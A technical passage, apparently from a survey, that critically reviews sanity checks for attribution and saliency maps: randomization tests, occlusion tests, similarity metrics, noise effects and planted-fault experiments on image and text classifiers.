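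Yona and Greenfeld's conclusion is more modest and more damaging to the test. They accept that nobody should debug or explain a model with a method that ignores it. But they argue that the requirement that a method depend on the model, properly applied, may be "too weak to provide meaningful distinctions" between existing methods, since both of the methods they tried met it. The corrected formula makes this weakness almost inevitable, because Λ(x) is non-zero as soon as one possible task changes the map, unless differences from several tasks happen to cancel out. A method can therefore pass because of a task that nobody cares about. Only a method that ignores the weights on every task, like an edge detector, is certain to fail. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method works better for a particular task, and using partly synthetic tasks like theirs to find out.

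### From photographs to sentences

The verdict on integrated gradients also depends on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran top-down randomization on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from the SST2 data set as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients with its usual factor (x − x̄) and without it, which leaves only the averaged gradient.

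On images, multiplying by the input made a large difference. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards. Their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the usual maps, in which the structure of the photograph remained visible. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also left out the multiplication in other methods. Every method they tried that computes ordinary gradients then reacted to randomization, as did DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input but still failed, so the multiplication cannot explain its failure.

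On text, neither version kept much resemblance to the original. The median cosine similarity was close to zero after randomization, with or without the factor. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain this by the way researchers turn the scores into something readable. BERT represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Nobody can interpret those numbers individually, so the score for a token is the sum

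Σ_d (x_d − x̄_d) · g_d

over all entries d of the embedding, where g_d is the averaged gradient for that entry. In a random network the g_d are positive about as often as negative, so the terms largely cancel, and chance decides whether the sum comes out positive or negative. All that survives of the input is the overall length of x − x̄, which influences how large the sum tends to be. If the tokens of a sentence have embeddings of similar length, this leaves no pattern for a reader to recognize. An image map has no comparable step, because each pixel keeps its own place and its own brightness.

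Their conclusion that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images needs qualification. They used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, so the measure changed along with the data. The contrast mostly disappears with signed rank correlation, which they computed for both. For images it dropped to about zero as soon as they randomized the last layer, and for text the median was also close to zero, with a wider spread. The samples were also small, with ten random trials per layer on a single example and a check on ten examples. The experiment supports the narrower claim that multiplying by the input preserves a visible outline in photographs, which a row of token scores doesn't have.

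Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure comes from the input. This is useful as long as people don't treat the map without the multiplier as a cleaner form of the same explanation, since it also loses completeness.

They also tried to measure how well the randomized networks' maps explained those networks, which bears on Yona and Greenfeld's argument. Their measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that a map predicts when the input changes with the actual change. For the usual form of integrated gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 12 million partway through the randomization. They took this as a sign that the explanations had become less trustworthy, probably because random weights make the function less smooth and the integral harder to approximate. But infidelity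 averages the squared errors in the predicted change in output, so it also grows when random weights inflate the output. When they randomized only the final layer, infidelity fell to 0.06. We therefore can't tell from the raw figures whether a random network's map explains that network accurately.

A similar dispute has arisen over sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to represent a language model's internal activations with a small number of active "features" at a time, hoping that each feature stands for a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A second language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted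 where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while a control that used fresh noise for every token scored near chance. Heap and colleagues acknowledge a possible reply, in line with Yona and Greenfeld's argument, that a random network preserves the sparse structure of language, so the autoencoder may be faithfully describing a simple computation. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect: features in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for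 a fully trained one, and they concluded that the usual metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations of all kinds against randomized networks, but treats full randomization as one of several comparisons. Others include re-initializing a single block and using a partly trained copy of the network, and each helps answer a different question about where an apparent finding comes from.

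## Occlusion tests that rank the methods in the opposite order

Yona and Greenfeld defended guided backpropagation by changing the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues, keeps to ordinary ImageNet photographs but adds an occlusion test. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the occlusion test, but worse on the randomization test.

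Binder and colleagues tested three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged their results over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they found the 30 square regions with the highest average score in the attribution map and replaced them one at a time with the same regions from a blurred copy. After each replacement, they recorded the network's softmax score, which is the probability it gives a class. A faster fall in this score indicates a better map. They ran the test with regions 15 pixels wide and again with regions 8 pixels wide. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, the 30 regions cover at most about 13% of the image at the larger width and 4% at the smaller.

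For comparison, they applied top-down randomization to the same networks. In ResNet-50, they continued until all 16 blocks were random. They divided each map by the square root of its mean squared score, so that the overall size of a method's scores would not affect the comparison, and then compared the maps by SSIM.

Binder and colleagues plot both sets of results as curves. They describe the gap under occlusion as substantial but give no figures for it in the text. A supplementary comparison uses mean squared difference, on which two unrelated maps whose scores average zero would differ by 2. After randomization, the gradient and integrated gradients maps differed from the originals by close to 2. Binder and colleagues suspect that noise in these maps accounts for much of the two methods' success.

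### What the reversal would show

Binder and colleagues found the opposite rankings surprising because they regard the two tests as counterparts. One progressively randomizes the model and the other the data, and in their view a map should depend on both. If occlusion measures faithfulness, guided backpropagation would be a faithful method that fails the randomization test, which undermines the case for rejecting methods that fail it. For LRP, the result mainly counts against ranking methods by SSIM, since a map that changes less than another may still change a lot.

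But a method can do well on an occlusion test without being faithful. If a network recognizes objects largely by their outlines, blurring the regions with the strongest edges will sharply lower its score. An edge detector would then do well on the occlusion test and fail the randomization test, just as guided backpropagation did.

The gradient's poor result is also ambiguous, because a gradient map can be exact and still highlight the wrong regions to occlude. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a pixel, while occlusion makes a large one. Where the output has saturated, the gradient is close to zero even though removing the pixel would change the output greatly.

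The tests also differ in scale. The occlusion test averages a map over whole regions, which removes much of its fine detail, whereas SSIM compares the detail inside small windows. Two maps with the same top-ranked regions get the same occlusion result even if their fine detail is completely different and their SSIM is low. This difference alone could explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

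### Blurring removes edges

A linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, shows how the replacement affects the result. Replacing pixel i with a value rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

If the replacement is black, rᵢ is 0 and the drop is wᵢxᵢ, which is the pixel's score under gradient × input. If the replacement comes from a blurred copy, the drop depends on how much the pixel differs from its surroundings. Blurring therefore has no effect in a uniform patch, even if the model relies heavily on that patch.

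| | Pixel in a uniform patch | Pixel on an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 2 |
| Brightness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Brightness in the blurred copy | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when blackened | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Drop in output when blurred | 0 | 0.8 |

The uniform patch contributes more than twice as much to the output as the edge, but a map that ranked the patch first would score worse on the blurring test than one that ranked the edge first. Similarly, a network might recognize a scene by the plain blue of the sky, which blurring would not change.

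Binder and colleagues had a good reason to choose blurring. It keeps a photograph's colours and removes only its texture, so the altered regions stand out less than randomly filled ones would. But blurring also favours maps that trace edges, as guided backpropagation's did in 2018. Such maps deserve a good score if the three networks do rely mainly on edges. However, the experiment cannot show whether guided backpropagation picked out the edges that mattered to the network or traced edges regardless of their importance.

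Running an edge detector through the same test would have helped to separate these possibilities. The paper does not list an edge detector or a random map among those it scored. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had already compared attribution methods with two controls, random rankings and a Sobel filter, which is a standard edge detector. Another easy control would have been a photograph multiplied by its own edge map, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown looks strikingly like some attribution maps.

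A more direct check is to measure how closely each map follows the edges in the photograph. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) defines a score that is high when a map's values change where the image has strong edges. If the maps that did best under blurring also had the highest edge scores, the advantage of guided backpropagation would seem less likely to reflect faithfulness.

### Unfamiliar images

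A network's score can also fall because the altered image is unlike its training images, whether or not the altered pixels mattered. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar appearance.

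They therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the network after every removal. By this standard, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels, so the result does not support the idea that guided backpropagation is especially good at this.

But retraining changes what the test measures, as Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows. Each of its 16 features contains a shared noise signal, and only four also contain the faint signal that determines the label. Hooker and colleagues call the other twelve uninformative, and they fault the test without retraining because accuracy drops quickly when they remove those twelve first. A linear model, however, can use the twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing them disables that model, so the test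 without retraining correctly shows that the model uses them. Retraining shows that a new model can predict the label without them, which is a fact about the data rather than the original model.

The effect of unfamiliar images was probably much smaller in Binder and colleagues' experiment, because they altered at most about 13% of each picture and used blurring. A finding by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) also eases the concern somewhat. In deletion tests, which replace the highest-ranked pixels first, most of the score accumulates while the image still resembles the training data.

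In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour. Networks then misclassified some photographs even though most of the content was still visible. Scores for attribution methods based on these alterations often failed to separate real maps from random ones. Deletion failed on all four networks tested, and the average colour failed on all three convolutional ones. The paper reports blurring as a failure only on AlexNet, an older classifier used here to tell cats from dogs. On this evidence, blurring, which Binder and colleagues chose, is the least bad of the three.

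Cohen and colleagues' alternative test uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the patches a map ranks highest so that they look like the network's second choice of class. The map scores well if the prediction switches to that class. On the convolutional networks, the three older tests all ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, first, but the new test ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefits from its scattered maps, because altering scattered pixels disturbs a network more. That cannot explain Binder and colleagues' result, since they blurred whole regions and the grainy gradient methods scored worse.

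The new test also matched people's preferences among maps more closely. That may not count in its favor, because the dispute began over maps that look right to people for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Different replacements, different winners

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and varied only the replacement for the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement. The replacements included black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels, but not blurring, so the study does not show how the ranking under blurring would compare.

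They also proved that the dependence arises even in a linear model. With black as the replacement, ordering the pixels by wᵢxᵢ gives the best possible score, so gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best order depends only on the weights wᵢ, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. (Their noise is positive on average, so it raises the output wherever a weight is positive, and the best score actually goes to the reverse of the gradient's order. The winner still depends on the replacement.)

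The same holds for infidelity, the measure that Kokhlikyan and colleagues used. Sarpong and Commey explain that each way of perturbing the input defines a different version of infidelity, with its own optimal attribution. A researcher who reports that one method is more faithful than another under occlusion has therefore also chosen which changes to the input should count.

Choosing a better replacement is difficult, according to Picard and colleagues, because replacements that remove more information also make images less natural. Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve this. If a network identifies a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow, so the image still contains the evidence the network uses.

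The choice of output also matters. Binder and colleagues recorded softmax scores, which depend on all the classes, while attribution maps usually explain the logit of one class. If two classes have logits of 5 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.95. If blurring raises the second logit to 5 without changing the first, that probability falls to 0.5, even though the blurring removed nothing that supported the first class.

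Tomsett and colleagues used methods from psychological testing to examine whether such measures are reliable. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and scored four attribution methods and the Sobel filter by removing the most relevant pixels first, by removing the least relevant pixels first, and by correlating each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. They concluded that these measures do not capture the same underlying property and can be unreliable for individual maps. Averaging over 1,000 photographs, as Binder and colleagues did, gives a steadier ranking of methods, but it does not show which method has the better map of a particular photograph.

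Some of the inconsistency may be avoidable. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) replaces removed pixels with a noisy estimate based on their neighbours instead of a fixed value. Rankings then agreed more closely with and without retraining, and whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. But measures that agree can still be wrong. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that unfamiliar images often make poor maps look superior.

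### The concessions of Binder and colleagues

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images, that different alterations give different measurements, and that the test is "not a perfect criterion". They defend it by pointing out that it assesses maps of a trained network, which is what people use, whereas randomization creates a network that nobody would deploy. This is an advantage for someone choosing a method for a particular classifier, but it doesn't help determine whether a method depends on the weights, because a test on one network cannot show whether the method would produce the same map for another.

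In the accepted version of their paper, they caution against relying on any single test and recommend a combination. Akter and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on occlusion in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treating its scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on.

Binder and colleagues also accept the original premise that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They would keep the similarity score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization changes a map at all, but stop using it to compare methods. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed in the 2018 experiments, could still fail that test.

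## Noise maps that get the best scores

A procedure that ignores the network and fills an attribution map with random numbers will pass the parameter randomization test. On the usual similarity measures, only a method whose maps before and after randomization are systematically opposed could score better. Binder and colleagues gave this as their first reason for not ranking methods by how much their maps change. It also shows that a method can pass the test without being faithful to the network. The problem matters in practice because gradient methods, which did well on the test, produce maps that look much like noise.

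### Why unrelated maps score best

Take a patch at the same position in two maps, A from the trained network and B from the randomized one. Its SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the scores. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the two maps tend to be bright in the same places and zero if there is no linear relation between them.

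Binder and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers patches with given means and a covariance that is not negative. Among these, the expected SSIM is lowest in absolute value when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The first factor does not depend on the covariance, and it cannot exceed 1 because 2μ_A μ_B is never larger than μ_A² + μ_B². The second factor falls as the covariance falls, so it is smallest when the covariance is zero.

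Suppose the scores range from 0 to 1, for which C₂ is conventionally 0.0009, and both patches have a variance of 0.04. A covariance of 0.02 (a correlation of 0.5) limits SSIM to 0.0409/0.0809, or about 0.51. A covariance of zero limits it to 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Independent noise patches have an expected covariance of zero, so noise reaches this low limit without using any information from the network. Negative covariances could push SSIM below zero, but Binder and colleagues point out that its absolute value would still be very small for noise.

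The same holds for rank correlation, which is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the covariance cannot be negative, the lowest possible value is zero, which is what unrelated maps get. (Binder and colleagues add that the ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do. This is not true in general, since a single extreme score can dominate the covariance of the scores but counts as only one rank.)

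Replacing similarity with a distance does not help either. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between two maps. Their scaling gives each map a mean squared score of 1, so expanding the square gives

E[(A − B)²] = 1 + 1 − 2E[AB]

For maps whose scores average zero, the squared difference between two normalized maps is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. It is 0 for identical maps and 2 for uncorrelated ones, so noise again gets the best result possible without a negative correlation. Binder and colleagues therefore suspected noise when the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

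However, a value of 2 does not show that a map is noisy. The gradient map of a linear model is its list of weights. Replacing those weights with unrelated ones that average zero also gives an expected difference of 2, although both maps are exact. The measure cannot distinguish a map that changed because the network did from one that would have been unrelated to the first even if the network had stayed the same.

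Noise also improves the score of a method that does carry information. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomization have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.8 but doubles both variances, so the correlation becomes

0.8 / √(2 × 2) = 0.4

Ranking methods by how much their maps change would now favor the noisy version, although the noise adds no information about either network and makes both maps harder to read. Noise lowers SSIM in much the same way. With original variances of 0.04, the upper limit of SSIM falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

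### Shattered gradients

Gradient maps are noisy partly because the output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant until a ReLU switches on or off, and then it jumps.

The number of pieces can grow very quickly with depth. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks. Ten copies in a row produce 512 peaks, with 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. Moving the input by 1/1,024 therefore reverses the sign of the gradient, although the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Trained networks are less extreme, but their gradients can vary in a similar way. Researchers call this gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues cite work by Balduzzi and colleagues from 2017, which found that the gradients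 of ReLU networks have statistics resembling those of noise. Gradient × input inherits the problem. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad suffer from it less because they average many gradients.

A shattered gradient is the exact derivative at that input, not a random error, and it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. In the example, though, it gives almost no information about the effect of a change large enough to see. A gradient map can therefore be faithful to the network in a narrow mathematical sense but of little use to someone who wants to know which part of a photograph mattered.

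Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that randomization may itself make gradients noisier, by an amount that depends on how the new weights are drawn. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, adding the noise only to the second map would lower the correlation to 0.57. So a large change in a gradient map may partly reflect what the network now computes and partly reflect shattering, and the similarity score does not separate the two.

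### Repeating the test on an unchanged network

An easy control for methods that draw new random numbers each time they run, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, is to run the method twice on the trained network, without randomizing the weights, and compare the two maps. A method that outputs pure noise gives a correlation of about zero even in this control, so a correlation of zero after randomization is no evidence that it responds to the weights.

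The control also helps with methods that mix signal and noise. In the example above, the maps from two runs on the trained network would have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance of each map is noise. The correlation of 0.4 after randomization should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than 1. If the maps of the randomized network are equally noisy, dividing 0.4 by 0.5 recovers the original correlation of 0.8. Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation.

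A method that outputs pure noise can pass or fail the test depending on how the program sets its random seed, the number a random number generator starts from. The same seed always produces the same sequence. If the program resets the seed to the same value before computing each map, the trained and randomized networks get identical noise, and the method fails. If the program uses a new seed for each map, the method passes with the best possible score.

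But repetition cannot expose a map that is a fixed but meaningless function of the weights. Suppose the program calculates its seed from a checksum of all the network's weights. The trained network then gets the same map every time, so the method passes the control. Changing any weight changes the checksum and therefore the whole map, so the method would also pass top-down randomization at the first step and single-layer randomization at every layer. Yet it never uses the image, so it would return the same map for a husky and a fireboat. An occlusion test would expose it, because its ranking of the pixels would on average be no better than a random one.

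Nobody would use such a method on purpose, but the test can also miss ordinary programming errors, just as it misses the swapped weights in the two-weight model. If a bug flips every map from left to right, the rank correlation between the trained and the random network's maps does not change.

### A pass as a certificate

None of this contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, who in 2018 offered the test as a way to reject methods, not to certify them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. The objection applies to people who infer more than that from a pass.

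*SUNY* (2023), which proposes a way of explaining convolutional networks, describes the parameter randomization test as validating whether an explanation method can be considered reliable. It reports that its own maps pass because they change significantly when the network's parameters are randomized, and illustrates this with one photograph.

A more explicit case comes from *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, in which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) introduce an image classifier called the Hindered Transformer, or HiT. An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. HiT restricts this mixing so that its final output is a sum of contributions from individual patches, and these contributions form its attribution map. In the randomization test, both rank correlation and Pearson's correlation dropped and then levelled off. Jeanneret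 and colleagues call the values relatively low, at less than 0.5, and write that this low similarity suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

The result does not support that conclusion, since a noise map would have had an even lower similarity. It supports only the weaker claim that HiT's maps depend on its weights, which was already clear from how they are computed.

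Jeanneret and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere in the paper. In an insertion test, they started from a blank image, restored regions of the original in the order given by the map, and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class rose. On ImageNet, HiT's own maps scored 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for an attention-based method, all computed on the same network. Insertion tests have the same problems with unnatural images as the occlusion tests discussed earlier, but a noise map would have no built-in advantage.

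### Averaging the noise out

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the test. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. They recommend 50 copies because using more changed the results little. If the noise in the maps had the same variance as the signal and were independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 maps would cut the noise variance to a fiftieth, and the correlation of 0.4 in the earlier example would return to about 0.78.

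They tried this with seven attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and randomizing the layers from the input upwards. SSIM rose sharply for the gradient-based methods, meaning they did worse, but barely changed for guided backpropagation and the LRP variant LRP-z⁺. This is what one would expect if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were.

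Averaging only slightly reduced the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Some noise may have remained, particularly if neighbouring copies of an image share it, but these figures suggest that noise is only part of the reason gradient methods appear to change more.

Besides requiring extra computation, averaging turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad, so the repaired test no longer evaluates the map that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that averaging blurs the distinction between the two methods, and that removing noise that belongs to a method may give unrepresentative results.

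Averaging also doesn't fix maps that contain no signal. The average of 50 noise maps is a fainter noise map, just as unrelated to the next one, and rescaling restores its strength. The checksum method ignores the image, so it returns the same map for all 50 copies and its excellent score doesn't change.

### Replacing the similarity score

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between the two maps. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins according to their value and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram,

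ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and highest if they are spread evenly over all of them. The test score is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map e to the fully randomized network's map ê:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, for example, the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's predictions are less certain, so a faithful map of it should be less informative. Uniform noise has nearly the maximum entropy for both the trained and the random network, so it scores close to zero instead of getting the best possible score.

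In the experiments, random attributions did consistently worse under this version than under the original test, but they did not always come last. LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly lower in some settings. None of the ten attribution methods consistently beat the others across the four networks, two for ImageNet and one each for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order.

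The entropy score has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record pixel positions. Shuffling all the scores in a map leaves its entropy unchanged, so a method that assigned the right scores to the wrong pixels would do as well as a correct one. The entropy score would also miss the mirrored maps from the earlier example.

A faithful method can still score poorly. If a linear model's trained weights and its random weights both follow a bell curve, the two gradient maps have similar histograms. The score is then close to zero, although the gradient describes both models exactly. A random network is less certain about the class, but its pixel scores are not necessarily spread more evenly.

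Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the results of all three versions of the test stayed the same under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods. Each new version beat it in 12 of the 16, often narrowly, and the highest score was 0.74. These scores measure consistency, which a test can have without measuring the quality of an explanation.

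They conclude that all ten attribution methods they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights, including guided backpropagation, which failed in 2018. Freshly generated random noise would also pass. A yes-or-no test supports a weaker claim that is easier to defend, but it gave no reason to prefer any of the ten methods to another.

### Planted faults

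If passing the test made a method useful for debugging, methods that pass should find faults in a network that other methods miss. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined this by planting faults. They used a network that distinguishes birds from dogs for some of the faults and networks trained on other data for the rest.

For the first fault, the researchers placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the background, and could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. They then compared each method's maps with two versions of a correct map. The first put all the attribution on the background. The second also weighted the background by the method's attribution map for the background alone.

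| Method | Verdict in 2018 | SSIM with the first answer | SSIM with the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passed | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | failed | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Higher similarity is better here, and random Gaussian maps had an average SSIM of only 0.000003. This comparison separates noise from real maps, which the randomization test cannot do. But the method that passed that test in 2018 did barely better here than the one that failed. The tasks of Yona and Greenfeld gave a similar result, with both methods finding the object that mattered. The second answer is also partly circular because it depends on another map from the same kind of method.

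For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared maps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and a network trained with the wrong one. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so none clearly revealed the bad labels, whether or not it had passed the randomization test. Perhaps a faithful map should have changed little, since both networks shared most of their training data. Even so, the maps would have been little help to someone searching for mislabelled images.

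They also made explanation maps for Fashion MNIST's pictures of clothing, using networks trained on other data. The gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing (SSIM of 0.70), but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated (rank correlation of 0.001).

The remaining fault was the accidental re-initialization of a network's weights. This is the same as the randomization test, so methods that pass that test should do well here by definition. To find out whether people would notice the fault, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the network's predictions, and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network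 for sale.

Participants firmly rejected the network with a re-initialized top layer because its predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. They were less sure about the network that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating with gradient maps was 2, compared with 4 for a sound network, but with integrated gradients both networks had a median of 3.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the task, since people can often judge a dog's breed for themselves. Users who could not check the predictions might have paid more attention to the maps. The study also did not test whether participants could tell a trained network's map from a random network's without seeing the predictions, so the perceptual question from the dispute about integrated gradients remained open.

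## A residual network whose output survives randomization

Noise can lower a map's similarity score when nothing in the network justifies a change. The test can also err in the other direction, by failing a correct map that stayed similar because the network did. The similarity score compares the maps from before and after randomization but does not measure how much the model's output changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* argues that the test therefore favors a changed map even when randomization has hardly affected the output.

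Binder and colleagues use a residual network to challenge the premise that every faithful map must change substantially under randomization. The network is an image classifier whose skip connections carry each block's input unchanged past that block's weights.

### Changes in the output and changes in the map

Recording the output along with the map gives four possible results.

| Output | Map | Result of the test | Evidence against the method? |
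|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Pass | No |
| Changed | Similar | Fail | Usually |
| Similar | Changed | Pass | Often |
| Similar | Similar | Fail | No |

If the network's output stays similar after randomization, a correct explanation map also changes little and fails the test, while a map of random noise passes.

The table uses "usually" and "often" because a map has to follow how the output depends on the input, and the output for one image is only a rough guide to that. At the input (1, 1), the two-weight model with weights (4, 1) has an output of 5. Doubling both weights raises the output to 10, but the first pixel still contributes four times as much as the second, so a correct map keeps the same ranking. Swapping the weights leaves the output at 5, but a correct map must now rank the second pixel first.

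If a method satisfies completeness, at least some of its scores must change when the output relative to the baseline changes. The scores can also change greatly while this relative output stays the same, because their changes can cancel.

### Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34

ResNet-34 processes an image in 16 blocks. A block that receives the activations s returns

ReLU(s + F(s))

where F stands for two convolutional layers and their normalization. The skip connection supplies the first term and the weighted path the second. (In three of the blocks, a small learned filter first adjusts s to a new size.)

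Binder and colleagues randomized the second convolutional layer of a single block and left the rest of the network as trained. They did this at four depths, from an early block to the last, for three ImageNet photographs labeled tench (a fish), golf ball and church. For each photograph and layer, they plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before randomization against those afterwards.

The two sets of logits remained clearly correlated. Binder and colleagues conclude that the model stays largely the same and that a faithful explanation should therefore stay similar. The result is striking because the layer in the last block holds about 2.4 million weights, roughly 11% of the network's total.

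A thousand logits are much better evidence than one, since a single logit might stay the same by coincidence. However, the text contains no correlation coefficients and no information on whether the network still recognized the tench. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every logit would leave it at 1 even though the network had become less certain. Some of the correlation may be unrelated to the photograph, since a network can give certain classes low logits on almost any image. Plotting the trained network's logits for the tench photograph against those for the church photograph would have shown how much correlation to expect from that alone.

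Binder and colleagues then computed LRP maps for the correct class before and after randomizing the layer in the last block (layer4.2.conv2 in Torchvision). They made one map by sending the output score back through both paths of the block, one through the skip connection alone, and one through the weighted path alone. The map from the skip connection stayed practically the same. The map from the weighted path changed strongly, but this path contributed less, so the combined map barely changed.

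These maps show where the similarity came from, but they cannot establish that it was correct, since LRP is one of the methods in dispute. The logits are better evidence because they do not depend on any explanation method.

### The part that stays constant

To extend the argument beyond LRP, Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above the block by a linear function. If v contains the weights of that function and θ the randomized weights, the logit becomes, apart from a constant,

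f(x; θ) = v · F(s(x); θ) + v · s(x) = A(x; θ) + B(x)

Randomization affects A but not B. Now take an explanation method E that is linear in the model, meaning that its map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their separate maps. Then

E{f} = E{A} + E{B}

and E{B} is the same before and after randomization. The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline are all linear in this sense, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

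A two-pixel example shows how a correct explanation can fail the randomization test. The input is (1, 1). The skip route has weights (4, 1), which represent the trained layers that process the skip connection's signal. The layer under test has weights (0.5, −0.5), which randomization replaces with (−0.4, 0.6).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip route | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained layer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
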